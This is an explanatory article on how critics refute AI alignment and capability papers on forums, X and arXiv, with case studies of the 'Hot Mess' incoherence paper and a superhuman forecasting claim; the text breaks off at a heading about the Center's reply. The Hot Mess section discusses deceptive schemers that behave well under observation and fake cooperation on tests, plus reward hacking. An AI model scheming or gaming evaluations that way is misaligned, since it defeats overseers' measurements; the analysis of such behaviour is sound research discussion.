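# Forum posts and social media threads as fast channels for refuting alignment papers

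## Where alignment papers are criticised outside peer review

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many alignment papers first reach readers as preprints, which authors put online before peer review or without it, usually on the free repository arXiv. Peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other specialists to judge a paper before accepting it, takes months, but critics online can often publish an argument or experiment against a paper's claim within days. They do so in a forum post, a thread (a chain of linked short posts by one author on the social network X) or a short preprint of their own. The term "informal refutation" covers any such challenge that is public and that no reviewer has vetted, including those that turn out to be wrong.

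Outside peer review, critics refute alignment papers mainly on X, arXiv and two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These channels have quite different rules, and the channel partly determines how quickly a refutation appears and how much of it a reader can still find a year later.

### How a paper comes out

When a paper is uploaded to arXiv, a volunteer moderator looks at it quickly, mainly to check that it is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's own description of the job, a moderator who sees no problem does nothing and the paper goes up. arXiv states that this is not peer review, and its moderators give authors no feedback.

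A paper submitted to arXiv after 14:00 US Eastern time on a Friday becomes public on Monday evening at the earliest. arXiv treats the period from 14:00 on Friday to 14:00 on Monday as a single day, during which the team can correct mistakes without creating a new version (*To replace an article*). The paper still carries Friday's date, because arXiv stamps each paper with its time of submission (*Submission Version Availability*). Moderation can delay release further, and a paper can even carry the identifier of a later month than the one in which it was submitted (*Availability of submissions*). These delays matter when measuring lag, the time between a paper's first public release and the first substantial refutation of it. If a critic responds on Wednesday, the lag is two days counted from release but five counted from the stamp.

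On the day of release, the company publishes a blog post with a headline and plainer language than the paper's, and the authors announce the work in a thread on X. Someone, often one of the authors, also puts a link post on LessWrong, a public forum where much alignment research appears. The link post briefly summarises the paper, links to it and has a comment section underneath. Many readers probably read only these summaries. Meanwhile, the team has sent the paper to a conference, which usually takes three or four months to decide. If the conference accepts it, the authors prepare a final version, and each conference has its own rules about what they can correct afterwards.

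Outsiders can rarely object to an alignment paper before its release unless the authors circulate drafts. Once it is out, they can reply to the thread announcing it or comment under a forum link post within minutes. Writing a full post or rerunning the experiment with released code takes days or weeks, and writing a critical preprint tends to take longer still. Company blogs often have no comment section, so critics have to object to a blog post's wording elsewhere, where its readers may never see the objection. Conference organisers pick specialists as reviewers, and outsiders usually have no part in the reviewers' decision, which may come long after the public argument has ended.

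### Who may post, and what stays

X has the loosest rules. Anyone with an account can post without prior review, and a critic can object directly under the authors' announcement, where the same audience can see it. Scholars can cite a thread by its web address, but this is a weak reference because the thread's author can delete it at any time. If the thread or the account disappears, the argument is lost unless somebody has saved a copy.

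LessWrong is open to anyone too, but it treats newcomers and regulars differently. According to a staff announcement from early 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, administrators review a new user's first contribution, while posts by "approved" users, meaning nearly everyone who has posted before, go live at once. The staff also tightened the rules on machine-written text. Anything a language model wrote or substantially revised must now go in a labelled block, and software rejects posts, even by approved users, that score too high on an automated test for such text. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who dictates drafts and has a model tidy them, asked in the comments whether whole posts would now need the label. The moderators answered that light editing of dictated text was fine.

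On LessWrong, a regular user can answer a paper within the hour, whereas an expert from outside, who may know more about the paper's methods, has to wait for a moderator to approve their first post. Moderators with many first posts to process have little time for each, and one of them has advised new authors to make their point clear in about three sentences at the top. Readers vote on each post and comment, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how many others see it. Authors can edit their posts later, so the text of a cited post may change.

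The Alignment Forum is a narrower site, which the LessWrong team built and still runs. It shares accounts and a database with LessWrong, and everything on it also appears there. When the team launched it in October 2018, it hoped to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review than a journal could. The founders thought that twenty years earlier they might have worked on a journal or a conference instead, but that the internet had made a forum more promising. The team repeated the argument in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), listing two of a forum's advantages as immediate publication and a "distributed rating of quality", by which it meant peer review. The team also hoped that the Forum would become the field's archive and library.

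The founders had a strong case on speed, but their comparison with journals is harder to sustain on how fully papers are reviewed. A journal editor finds reviewers for each paper, and the authors must answer them or lose the publication. On a forum, people comment on what interests them, so a weak paper may get no careful reader, and authors can ignore objections without any formal penalty. Criticism of published papers also doesn't seem to have been prominent in the original plan. Before the launch, the team asked 34 invited users how often they wanted to see each of eight kinds of content, including new theory, new machine-learning research and forecasting. None of the eight was checking published work or repeating its experiments to see whether the results hold. The closest was informal discussion of research methods and assumptions, which scored 4.1 out of 5, just behind new research.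 Some people in the field have since concluded that it needs a journal. *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a peer-reviewed one and calls peer review "a crucial public good".

In 2021, only 50 to 100 members could post on the Forum without review, and they could also promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. Anyone else can submit a text and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. In the meantime the text is already public on LessWrong, where its author can edit it and anyone can discuss it. A non-member's refutation therefore loses little time, though its author has to wait for the Forum's approval, which may carry some weight with readers who trust the Forum's selection.

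The Alignment Forum's membership process has caused friction. One academic, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, objected to the use of LessWrong as a stepping stone to joining. The writer had not wanted a review of interpretability research to appear only on LessWrong, because a general academic audience would see the site as a forum about rationality. An administrator replied that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people itself. A scholar who thinks a venue looks odd is less likely to publish a refutation there, and perhaps less likely to cite one.

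arXiv has the strictest rules of the four. Since January 2026 a first-time submitter has needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field; before that, an email address from a recognised institution was enough. Endorsers vouch for the person and the fit with the subject, and arXiv does not expect them to verify the work. A limit on numbers followed in October. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained it by the flood of new papers, which AI tools have helped to cause: arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier. A submitter may now post two new papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round this by having different co-authors submit, a way out that a critic working alone does not have. The blogger also wondered whether the limit covers replacements of existing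 papers. It does not: authors can replace a paper freely up to its fifth version and once a week after that, so they have ample room to correct one after criticism.

arXiv has also become harsher on careless use of AI. An author who submits unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risks a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. That is a real danger for anyone who drafts a rebuttal in an evening with a chatbot's help. Most of the disputes in the following sections predate these changes, and their critics had an easier way in.

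arXiv has a format for short refutations, the "comments-on" paper. Under arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*, such a note need not be a complete paper, but it must give the identifier of the work it discusses and pass normal moderation. Each critic may post one comment per paper, and the original authors may post a reply. Any further rounds have to take the form of new versions of those two documents. In principle this is close to ideal, since the objection and the answer are kept in the same permanent collection.

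arXiv typically declines opinion pieces and very short work, and since October 2025 its computer science section has taken position papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Moderators will probably accept a critique that reports a new experiment, but they may reject one whose only point is that the authors misuse a word.

A refutation that gets onto arXiv stays there, because every public version of a paper remains readable even after the authors withdraw it. In February 2026 arXiv also arranged for two outside bodies, the archive Portico and the German National Library of Science and Technology, to preserve its holdings, according to a press release on Library Technology Guides (2026). Scholars can cite a particular version by its number, and critics can compare a paper's text before and after their objection. By contrast, a company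 can change a headline on its blog without leaving a public history for readers to consult.

### What a refutation attacks

A refutation can have any of four targets, so people who argue over whether a critic was right often have different targets in mind.

- The data or the code. A scoring script cuts off long answers, for example, and so marks correct ones as wrong.
- The inference from the results. Larger models disobey more often in a test, and the authors conclude that size causes disobedience, although the larger models also had different training.
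- The meaning of a term. The authors call a model deceptive whenever it states a falsehood, and the critic replies that a mistake is not a deception.
- The publicity. The paper reports an effect in one small model under artificial conditions, and the company's headline is about "AI systems".

Criticisms of a paper's code, inferences, terms and publicity each need a different kind of evidence. Anyone with the materials can rerun the code, which usually settles the question, though a real bug may make no difference to the main result. Checking an inference means considering whether another explanation fits the same numbers, which may require a new experiment. Disputes over terms can stay open indefinitely, since both sides may agree on every measurement and still disagree about what to call the result. Publicity is the easiest to check, by comparing the announcement with the paper, but showing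 that the announcement misrepresents the paper doesn't show that the experiment is flawed.

A single verdict on a refutation is usually too coarse. A critic may be right that a company overclaimed, stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the results support, but wrong that the results themselves are an artefact. The authors may respond by defending data that nobody had questioned, without addressing the headline. The remedy also depends on what was criticised. A company can correct a headline without revising the paper, and arXiv's version history will then show no sign that anyone objected.

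### The six disputes

The following sections cover the disputes in order of lag, from shortest to longest. Each account gives the lag, the critic's identity and stake in the outcome, the type of error, the authors' reply and the effect on the paper. A stake might be a rival method or earlier work that the paper contradicts. A critic with a stake may still be right, but the stake is a reason to check what the critic left out. The effect is sometimes an unattributed revision, a change that the authors make after outside criticism without mentioning that criticism in the paper.

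These six cases are included because they are well documented, with dated posts and enough public exchange to reconstruct who argued what. They are not a random sample. Refutations that nobody read leave little to study, as do errors that critics reported by email and the authors quietly fixed. Famous laboratories and critics with an audience are probably overrepresented. The cases can show how informal refutation works and some of the ways it fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often such critics are right in general.

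## Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper and the LessWrong critique of February 2026

Much alignment research starts from the worry that a very capable AI system will competently pursue a goal its developers never intended. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether advanced systems might instead fail by making different mistakes each time. The five authors did the work in the summer of 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their arXiv preprint is dated Friday, 30 January 2026, and ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting. A blog post on Anthropic's alignment site and a thread on X also presented the results.

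RobertM (2026) posted the refutation, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, on LessWrong on Wednesday, 4 February. He accused the paper of misleading readers about what had been measured and what followed from it. The post came five days after arXiv's date stamp, but only two or three days after the paper's actual release after the weekend. In a note at the top, he admitted that the post was more rushed and more snarky than it should have been, and explained that he thought it important to get it out soon.

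RobertM, a developer and administrator of LessWrong, had no competing method to defend, but he held a view that the paper challenges. He expected that a misaligned superintelligence would be a deceptive schemer, meaning a system that behaves well under observation while pursuing its own goal.

### How the authors measure incoherence

The authors put the same question to the same model many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary. The distance between the average answer and the right one is the bias. The variance is the average squared distance of the single answers from their own average. The two add up to the total error, and the authors call the variance's share of it "incoherence":

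Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0. Its error is 4, and its incoherence is 0/4, or 0. Another model answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average answer is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4. Its error is also 4, and its incoherence is 4/4, or 1. The models have the same error, but only the first looks as if it is aiming at the wrong target.

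Because incoherence is a share, it doesn't depend on how large the errors are. RobertM illustrated this with a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. In the example above, that model's answers would average 10.000001, and a typical answer would miss by about 0.03. Its error is 0.001000000001 and its incoherence 0.999999999, so a model that hardly errs gets almost the worst possible score. The authors intended the measure to work this way because they wanted to know what the remaining errors look like as models improve and errors shrink.

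### What the experiments found

The main tests used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. They also tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-Bench) and answered questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether they would want to survive.

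For every task and model, failures were more incoherent when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions might explain this, since models reason longer on them. To rule that out, the authors collected 30 attempts at each question and compared the longer half with the shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts were more incoherent.

The "Hot Mess" paper also reports two ways to lower incoherence. Raising the models' reasoning budget, a setting that allows more thinking, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias did not change. An AI agent that acts in the world can rarely use averaging, because it can't take an action back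 and try again.

The results on model size were mixed. The authors sorted the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest group.

Another experiment used small models that the authors trained themselves. Each learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

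f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which describes a bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl 50 times more curved in some directions than in others, so it was awkward to descend. Larger models had both less bias and less variance, but the bias fell much faster. The authors concluded that the models learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

In the abstract they inferred that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The blog post gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. The argument also reached people outside alignment research. On Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, a submission by salkahfi, *How does misalignment scale with model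 intelligence and task complexity?*, had 241 points and 79 comments within about four days. One commenter, who builds AI tools for long tasks, concluded from it that each session's task should be small.

### The everyday sense of "incoherence"

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, incoherent people contradict themselves or work against their own aims. The paper's score compares separate attempts at the same task, each of which might be well reasoned. Yet "Hot Mess" introduced the score with the question of whether AI will take "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal", and the blog post used the phrase "self-undermining behavior". A reader would assume that the experiments had measured such behaviour. RobertM added that by this score a rock counts as extremely coherent, as does a broken model that gives the same answer to everything.

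Other readers made the same criticism. One, who had read only the blog post, compared the paper to a researcher naming a piece of mathematics after something in human minds and then announcing discoveries about minds, a mistake described in the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Another pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player would look incoherent. That doesn't undermine the experiments, which mostly used tasks with one correct outcome, but it is a good reason not to apply the score to open-ended work.

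The authors largely conceded. The first to reply agreed that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This author also listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, later accepted the point about the broken model but held that the score is undefined for a rock, because a rock has no training objective.

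RobertM also called the measure uninteresting, which was a weaker objection. He asked why a model with tiny errors and a score near 1 should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be much safer than one with consistent errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. David Johnston, a commenter, argued more fully that if an AI becomes very good at achieving things in general before it acquires the right goal, it will usually know the best route to its wrong goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. He cited an agent that learned to run right in a platform game when its trainers wanted it to collect a coin. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that kind of development.

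RobertM replied that a deceptive schemer could look incoherent but friendly during the measurement. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the framework covers schemers, because they consistently bring about an unwanted outcome and so show up as bias. He is right in principle, but the bias appears only if the model acts on its hidden goal during the test. A schemer that pretends to cooperate on exam questions will make the same scattered mistakes as an honest model. The measure is therefore useful for studying ordinary errors but of little use for studying deception.

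### Does incoherence grow with size?

"Hot Mess" describes the effect of model size as "experiment-dependent" in its abstract, but adds that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. RobertM objected to this emphasis, and his objection changed within days. The early version survives in the summary of an audio narration, where he countered that "in most settings they are more coherent". In the body of the post, he wrote that coherence had increased with size in almost every experiment.

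Johnston checked this against the paper's figures and called it false. Sonnet 4 was more coherent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less coherent on others. On one task the larger Claude Opus 4 was less coherent than Sonnet 4, and the Qwen3 results went up and down. RobertM admitted he had been sloppy and edited the post. In the edited version of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, he calls the authors' statement "technically true" and the results "mixed at best (leaning against)". In the body, he now says that coherence was unchanged or increased in most experiments. He also moved this complaint from first to second place in his summary, behind the one about terminology, and credited Johnston at the top of the post.

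He had some evidence for the softened claim. The authors had also tested Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Qwen3 also showed increases. RobertM dismissed them as noise, while the authors saw a real pattern in which variance shrinks too slowly on hard questions. Neither side offered a statistical test that would settle the disagreement.

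By Sohl-Dickstein's count, more intelligence clearly went with more incoherence in two of three settings, and the relationship was mixed in the third. The mixed setting is the one with language models. The other two appear to be the toy optimiser and a survey from his 2023 blog post, in which experts judged smarter animals, people, organisations and machines to be less coherent. RobertM thought it unserious to present the survey alongside the experiments. The survey recorded opinions about coherence in the everyday sense, not as a share of variance, so it can't corroborate a measurement of that share.

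The paper's weaker conclusion was that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. This fits the data, since larger models showed no improvement on the hardest questions. RobertM argued that the evidence contradicted a similar claim in the blog post, that larger models don't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems. His own reading of the Gemma results shows why he was wrong about this.

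### From exam questions to superintelligence

The most consequential objection came from RobertM, who argued that even if every experiment had supported the paper's thesis, the results wouldn't justify its conclusions about alignment problems in future superintelligent systems. His example was the toy optimiser, where small models missed the target because they couldn't follow the path. That is different from pursuing a different goal, so this kind of bias is a poor model of misalignment.

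Johnston, the paper's most careful defender in the discussion, still considered the toy result relevant because, if bias falls faster than variance, models may learn the right target before they become effective at pursuing any target. But he thought a well-calibrated account would have called the paper "extremely weak evidence" that powerful AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, a much more cautious claim than the one in the abstract.

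Sohl-Dickstein defended the extrapolation by arguing that progress in AI has rested on scaling laws, regular relations between a model's size and its error that often hold from toy systems up to very capable ones. He trusted such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. That preference is reasonable, but extrapolation needs a regular trend, and "Hot Mess" itself reported an inconsistent relation between size and incoherence. His better argument was that if incoherence reliably rises with the length of a task, and smarter models take on longer tasks, their failures will become more scattered.

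RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also argued about whether training tends to produce coherent agents. "Hot Mess" had noted that systems which optimise one fixed goal are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning roughly that a system picked at random would almost never be one. RobertM pasted in a rebuttal he had Claude Opus 4.5 write, in which Claude argued that systems that can do arithmetic or produce grammatical English are measure zero too, and that developers train for those abilities deliberately. Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude was correct and that this was his point, since every interesting property takes hard work. RobertM had already argued in his post that AI companies are doing that work, because they want systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein countered that the companies push down the total error and put no real pressure on how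 it divides into bias and variance. That is true of how they train, but it doesn't predict whether bias or variance will shrink faster.

The discussion section of "Hot Mess" limits the paper's forecast more than anything in the critique does. It divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers really wanted. The authors expected variance and the first kind of bias to approach zero as models improve. If the developers had trained on a faulty objective, that fault would then account for nearly all of the remaining error, and incoherence would approach zero. A superintelligent system with a badly chosen objective would therefore fail consistently. The authors believed that their test tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind, so the experiments can't show how likely that outcome is. They sensibly concluded that researchers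 should work on goal misspecification and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring.

The author who replied first also conceded part of this objection, agreeing that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

### The charge of machine writing

RobertM also asserted that a language model had written much of the blog post, and he suspected that this had contributed to its exaggerations. His only evidence was the post's style. Neither author who replied confirmed or denied it. Sohl-Dickstein said that the team had put the post together much more hastily than the paper, which would explain the exaggerations equally well. The charge remains unproven and has no bearing on whether any particular sentence in the post is true.

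### Does longer reasoning cause incoherence?

RobertM had not disputed the result on reasoning length and even thought the authors could have honestly reported a finding there. Other readers did question it. One asked whether it was trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance, so the share of variance must go up. That doesn't follow, as a multiple-choice question with four options shows. If each answer is scored by its squared distance from the right one, and the model spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 0.93. A model that guesses blindly has an incoherence of only 0.5, because its average answer is far from the truth, which makes the bias larger. More mistakes can therefore mean less incoherence, so the authors' finding is not true by definition.

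A separate LessWrong post made a more serious criticism. Its writer accepted the correlation between length and incoherence, and credited the paper with comparing long and short attempts at the same question, but proposed another explanation: for many questions, short plausible arguments can support only one or two of the options, while longer ones can support several. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model produced them, so the pattern would reflect the questions and would not be evidence about the models.

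Nobody in the exchange tested this idea, but "Hot Mess" gives it some support. When the researchers lengthened the reasoning by raising the budget, incoherence went slightly down for most models. It should have gone up if long reasoning itself made models erratic. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps models notice and correct mistakes, but acknowledge that they did not investigate mechanisms. The alternative explanation fits the toy optimiser less well, because that experiment has no answer options and incoherence still rose with every step. The correlation may be enough to predict how models fail on long tasks, but it remains open whether long reasoning itself causes the incoherence.

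Another newcomer to the forum accepted the finding but thought that the score lumped together different failures. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values badly. The writer proposed rerunning the failed tasks with the forgotten instruction repeated just before the decision, and predicted that this would fix most of them, but reported no results.

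### What the authors changed

Sohl-Dickstein's reply had not appeared on the page by 12 February, eight days after the critique. When he did reply, he opened with an apology. He wrote that more people would read the blog post than the paper, so the team should have put more of its effort into the post. He agreed that parts of the post were sloppy and wrote, "This was my fault – I'm sorry." The team had revised the post by then. He still considered RobertM's view of the paper incorrect.

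RobertM had quoted the original post at length, which makes it possible to compare the wording before and after.

| Original blog post | Revised blog post |
|---|---|
| "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
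| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | "Limitations of our framework" |

The replacement in the last row is the most substantial. RobertM had dismissed the original item as "slop". Hägele and colleagues now explain that the measure needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what they can confidently measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. This partly answers the objection about schemers. They also now write "error incoherence" in most places and single out the result on long tasks as their most robust. They kept the power plant, the French poetry and a summary at the top in which failures become dominated by "incoherence rather than systematic misalignment", with no qualifier.

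The authors revised the arXiv paper more lightly. The abstract of the first version, which RobertM also quoted, called the measured quantity "incoherence". The current abstract uses "error-incoherence" in the definition, in the sentence on model size and in the statement that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the problem, but elsewhere it still describes larger models as "more incoherent". It also keeps the forecast about industrial accidents, including the claim that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. The objection to the term thus changed the abstract, but the objection to the extrapolation did not, although one author had agreed that some of the writing went too far.

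This is an unattributed revision. Sohl-Dickstein said on the forum that the team had updated the blog post in response to concerns raised there. But the revised post has no correction notice, and the acknowledgements in the post and the paper name the same eight people, with no mention of RobertM, Johnston or LessWrong. Readers who compare the arXiv versions can see that the term changed, but not why.

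In early April, the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on ICLR's website still used plain "incoherence". It described the models themselves as becoming more incoherent as they reasoned, whereas the arXiv abstract refers to their failures. The authors probably submitted the ICLR text before the dispute, and nobody had replaced it. Anyone who found the paper through the conference page would have read wording that its authors had already agreed was confusing.

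## The 2024 claim of superhuman AI forecasting and its critics on X

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, announced an AI system that it said could forecast world events at a "superhuman" level. It faced a larger and angrier group of critics than the "Hot Mess" team did, but stood by what it had written, whereas the "Hot Mess" team apologised for its blog post and revised it. The forecasting claim was about what AI can do, so it isn't strictly alignment research, but it came from a prominent safety organisation, and many of its critics were regulars on the same forums.

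Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced the system, a bot named FiveThirtyNine, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* on 8 September. They offered it as an answer to Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who had recently said that AI would need 15 or 20 years to forecast at a superhuman level. Their technical report was four pages long. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, announced the bot in a thread on X that passed 500,000 views within two days, according to FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems and soon joined the critics.

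### The bot and its test

FiveThirtyNine combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search engine and a long prompt. When a user entered a question, the model searched for news articles, summarised the key facts and listed reasons why the event might or might not happen. It then weighed the reasons, corrected for the press's preference for bad and sensational news, and gave a probability.

Testing a forecaster on new questions can take months, so the team used questions about past events. It chose 177 from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the chances of future events into a crowd forecast. The team believed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it chose events from after that date. It also restricted the bot's searches to articles from before a certain date, so the bot would know no more than the human forecasters had. The bot's accuracy was 87.7 per cent, plus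 or minus 1.4 points, compared with 87.0 per cent for the crowd.

The bot's lead was half the stated margin of error, and Phan and colleagues wrote in their evaluation that it had performed "just as well as" the crowd. They justified calling it "superhuman" by arguing that crowds are mostly superhuman.

The post did not explain what "accuracy" meant, and a forum reader had to guess. In forecasting papers it is usually the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, so that 51 per cent and 99 per cent count the same. Most of the later argument used the Brier score instead:

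Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25.

### Halawi's thread on X

Danny Halawi was the lead author of *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, a February 2024 preprint that the Center's report cited. He replied on X on Monday evening, US time (X post IDs encode the posting time). The lag was a day or two, at least as short as in the "Hot Mess" dispute, although the first full written critique did not appear until Thursday.

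Halawi had run the Center's code, with the same models, prompts and search, on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. The bot's score was about halfway between the crowd's and that of someone who always says 50 per cent.

He chose later questions because he thought GPT-4o had information about events after its official cutoff. His example was that the model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which was also the subject of a Metaculus question. This example is weak because Johnson took over in late October, and a cutoff of "October 2023" might include the whole month. Neel Nanda found a better example, an earthquake in November that the model seemed to have information about. The blogger Scott Alexander reported this a week later in Astral Codex Ten's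 *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024).

On LessWrong, one reader thought the replication had gone so badly that somebody else should check its method. Another considered the Brier score of 0.195 respectable, because Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, reports 0.17 for itself. A third explained that Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, because nobody can score better than about 0.25 on coin flips, while anyone scores well on questions whose answer is nearly certain. The bot had clearly lost when compared on the same questions.

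Halawi had a stake in the dispute. His own, more elaborate system had fallen short of the crowd, and the Center now seemed to have beaten it with a prompt. His thread also gave readers little detail to check. But if anything, his test favored the bot. The events had already happened and the bot still used the Center's search, so any later information the search returned would have helped it.

### How later information leaks into a test on past events

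The Center's announcement also appeared on LessWrong, under the title *AI forecasting bots incoming*. The best comments on that post were about leakage in the search, which happens when a forecaster being tested gets information from after the date of its supposed forecast.

Suppose forecasters on Metaculus are considering whether an invented airline, Norvia, will stop flying before 1 December 2023. On 25 October, their combined forecast is 30 per cent. Norvia goes bankrupt on 18 November. In September 2024, a researcher puts the question to a bot and limits its searches to articles from before 25 October 2023. The bot can still pick up the answer in several ways.

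1. The model's training data includes some text from late November, despite the official cutoff, so the model has already read about the bankruptcy.
2. A newspaper ran an article about Norvia's debts on 10 October and added a paragraph about the bankruptcy in November. The page still has its October date, so the search returns it.
3. Another October article is unchanged, but the sidebar next to it shows current headlines, including one about stranded Norvia passengers.
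4. The search engine ranks old articles by their importance today. Articles that warned of a bankruptcy have risen since November, and articles about Norvia's new routes have sunk. The bot reads only genuine October text, but nobody could have made that selection in October.

If all this moves the bot's forecast to 90 per cent, its Brier score on the question is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, compared with (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for the crowd. The bot looks like a far better forecaster than the crowd, even though it may not have predicted anything.

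On his first attempt, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found an article that had been updated after the search cutoff. He searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", one of the Center's own examples, with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. He then read the bot's source code and concluded that it would have accepted the article, which was partly wrong. After a comment from AdamK, apparently the co-author Adam Khoja, he checked again and found that the code also looked for tags showing when a page was last updated. He added a correction to his comment, said he doubted that such tags were reliable, and offered to bet that the bot would do worse than advertised on real future events.

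The writer Gwern Branwen raised the ranking problem in the same discussion and called it a surprising mistake for an expert in benchmarks to make. It is harder to fix than the other problems because a date filter does not help when all the articles really are old.

Both showed that leakage could have produced the Center's result, but not that it had. The lead over the crowd was 0.7 points, so leaked answers to a handful of the 177 questions would have been enough to produce it.

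### FutureSearch and the meaning of "superhuman"

The first full critique, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, appeared on LessWrong on 12 September. Nikos Bosse, Peter Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) wrote it on behalf of FutureSearch and began by declaring a conflict of interest, because much of the company's work would be obsolete if a thin layer of software around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. They ran no new test of the bot and relied on Halawi and other critics for evidence of its failures. They added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after a statistical adjustment of its probabilities, and asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way.

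FutureSearch also criticised three earlier papers with similar claims. One tested 31 questions and treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so by this standard it was equivalent to always answering 50 per cent. Another paper used Manifold questions that resolved within two weeks, probably a weak human baseline. FutureSearch considered the third, Halawi's, by far the best of the four, but faulted its abstract for saying that the system "nears" the crowd. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a large gap by the paper's own standards. FutureSearch was using Halawi's replication, so its criticism of how he presented his own results makes its commercial interest a little less worrying.

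The first version of FutureSearch's post wrongly said that the Center had compared its bot with the average of five random forecasts rather than with the Metaculus crowd. The technical report mentioned five sampled forecasts per question without making clear whose they were, and at least one other reader misunderstood it in the same way. FutureSearch removed the claim on the day of publication and noted the change at the end of the post.

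The Center's argument that crowds are superhuman has some basis. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, about 0.117 on average. Their average forecast is 70 per cent, which scores 0.09. A crowd's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, because some of their errors cancel out.

But the best of the three people still beat the crowd easily. Some forecasters do so regularly, and researchers call those with an exceptional long-term record superforecasters. FutureSearch cited a Brier score of 0.146 for a group of them, against 0.195 for all participants on the same platform. A bot that matches the crowd is therefore better than most individuals but may be well behind the best ones, whereas people call a chess program superhuman to mean that it beats the world champion.

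FutureSearch proposed a milder definition, under which a superhuman forecaster consistently beats the crowd on a large random set of questions from a good platform. A bot that matches the crowd would be "human-level". By that standard, the Center's result didn't support its headline even if nothing had leaked. FutureSearch accepted that AI could already be better than average or even experienced human forecasters, which was part of what the Center had claimed. But it thought it very unlikely that any existing system came close to the crowd or to the top 2 per cent of Metaculus users.

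### What the Center replied

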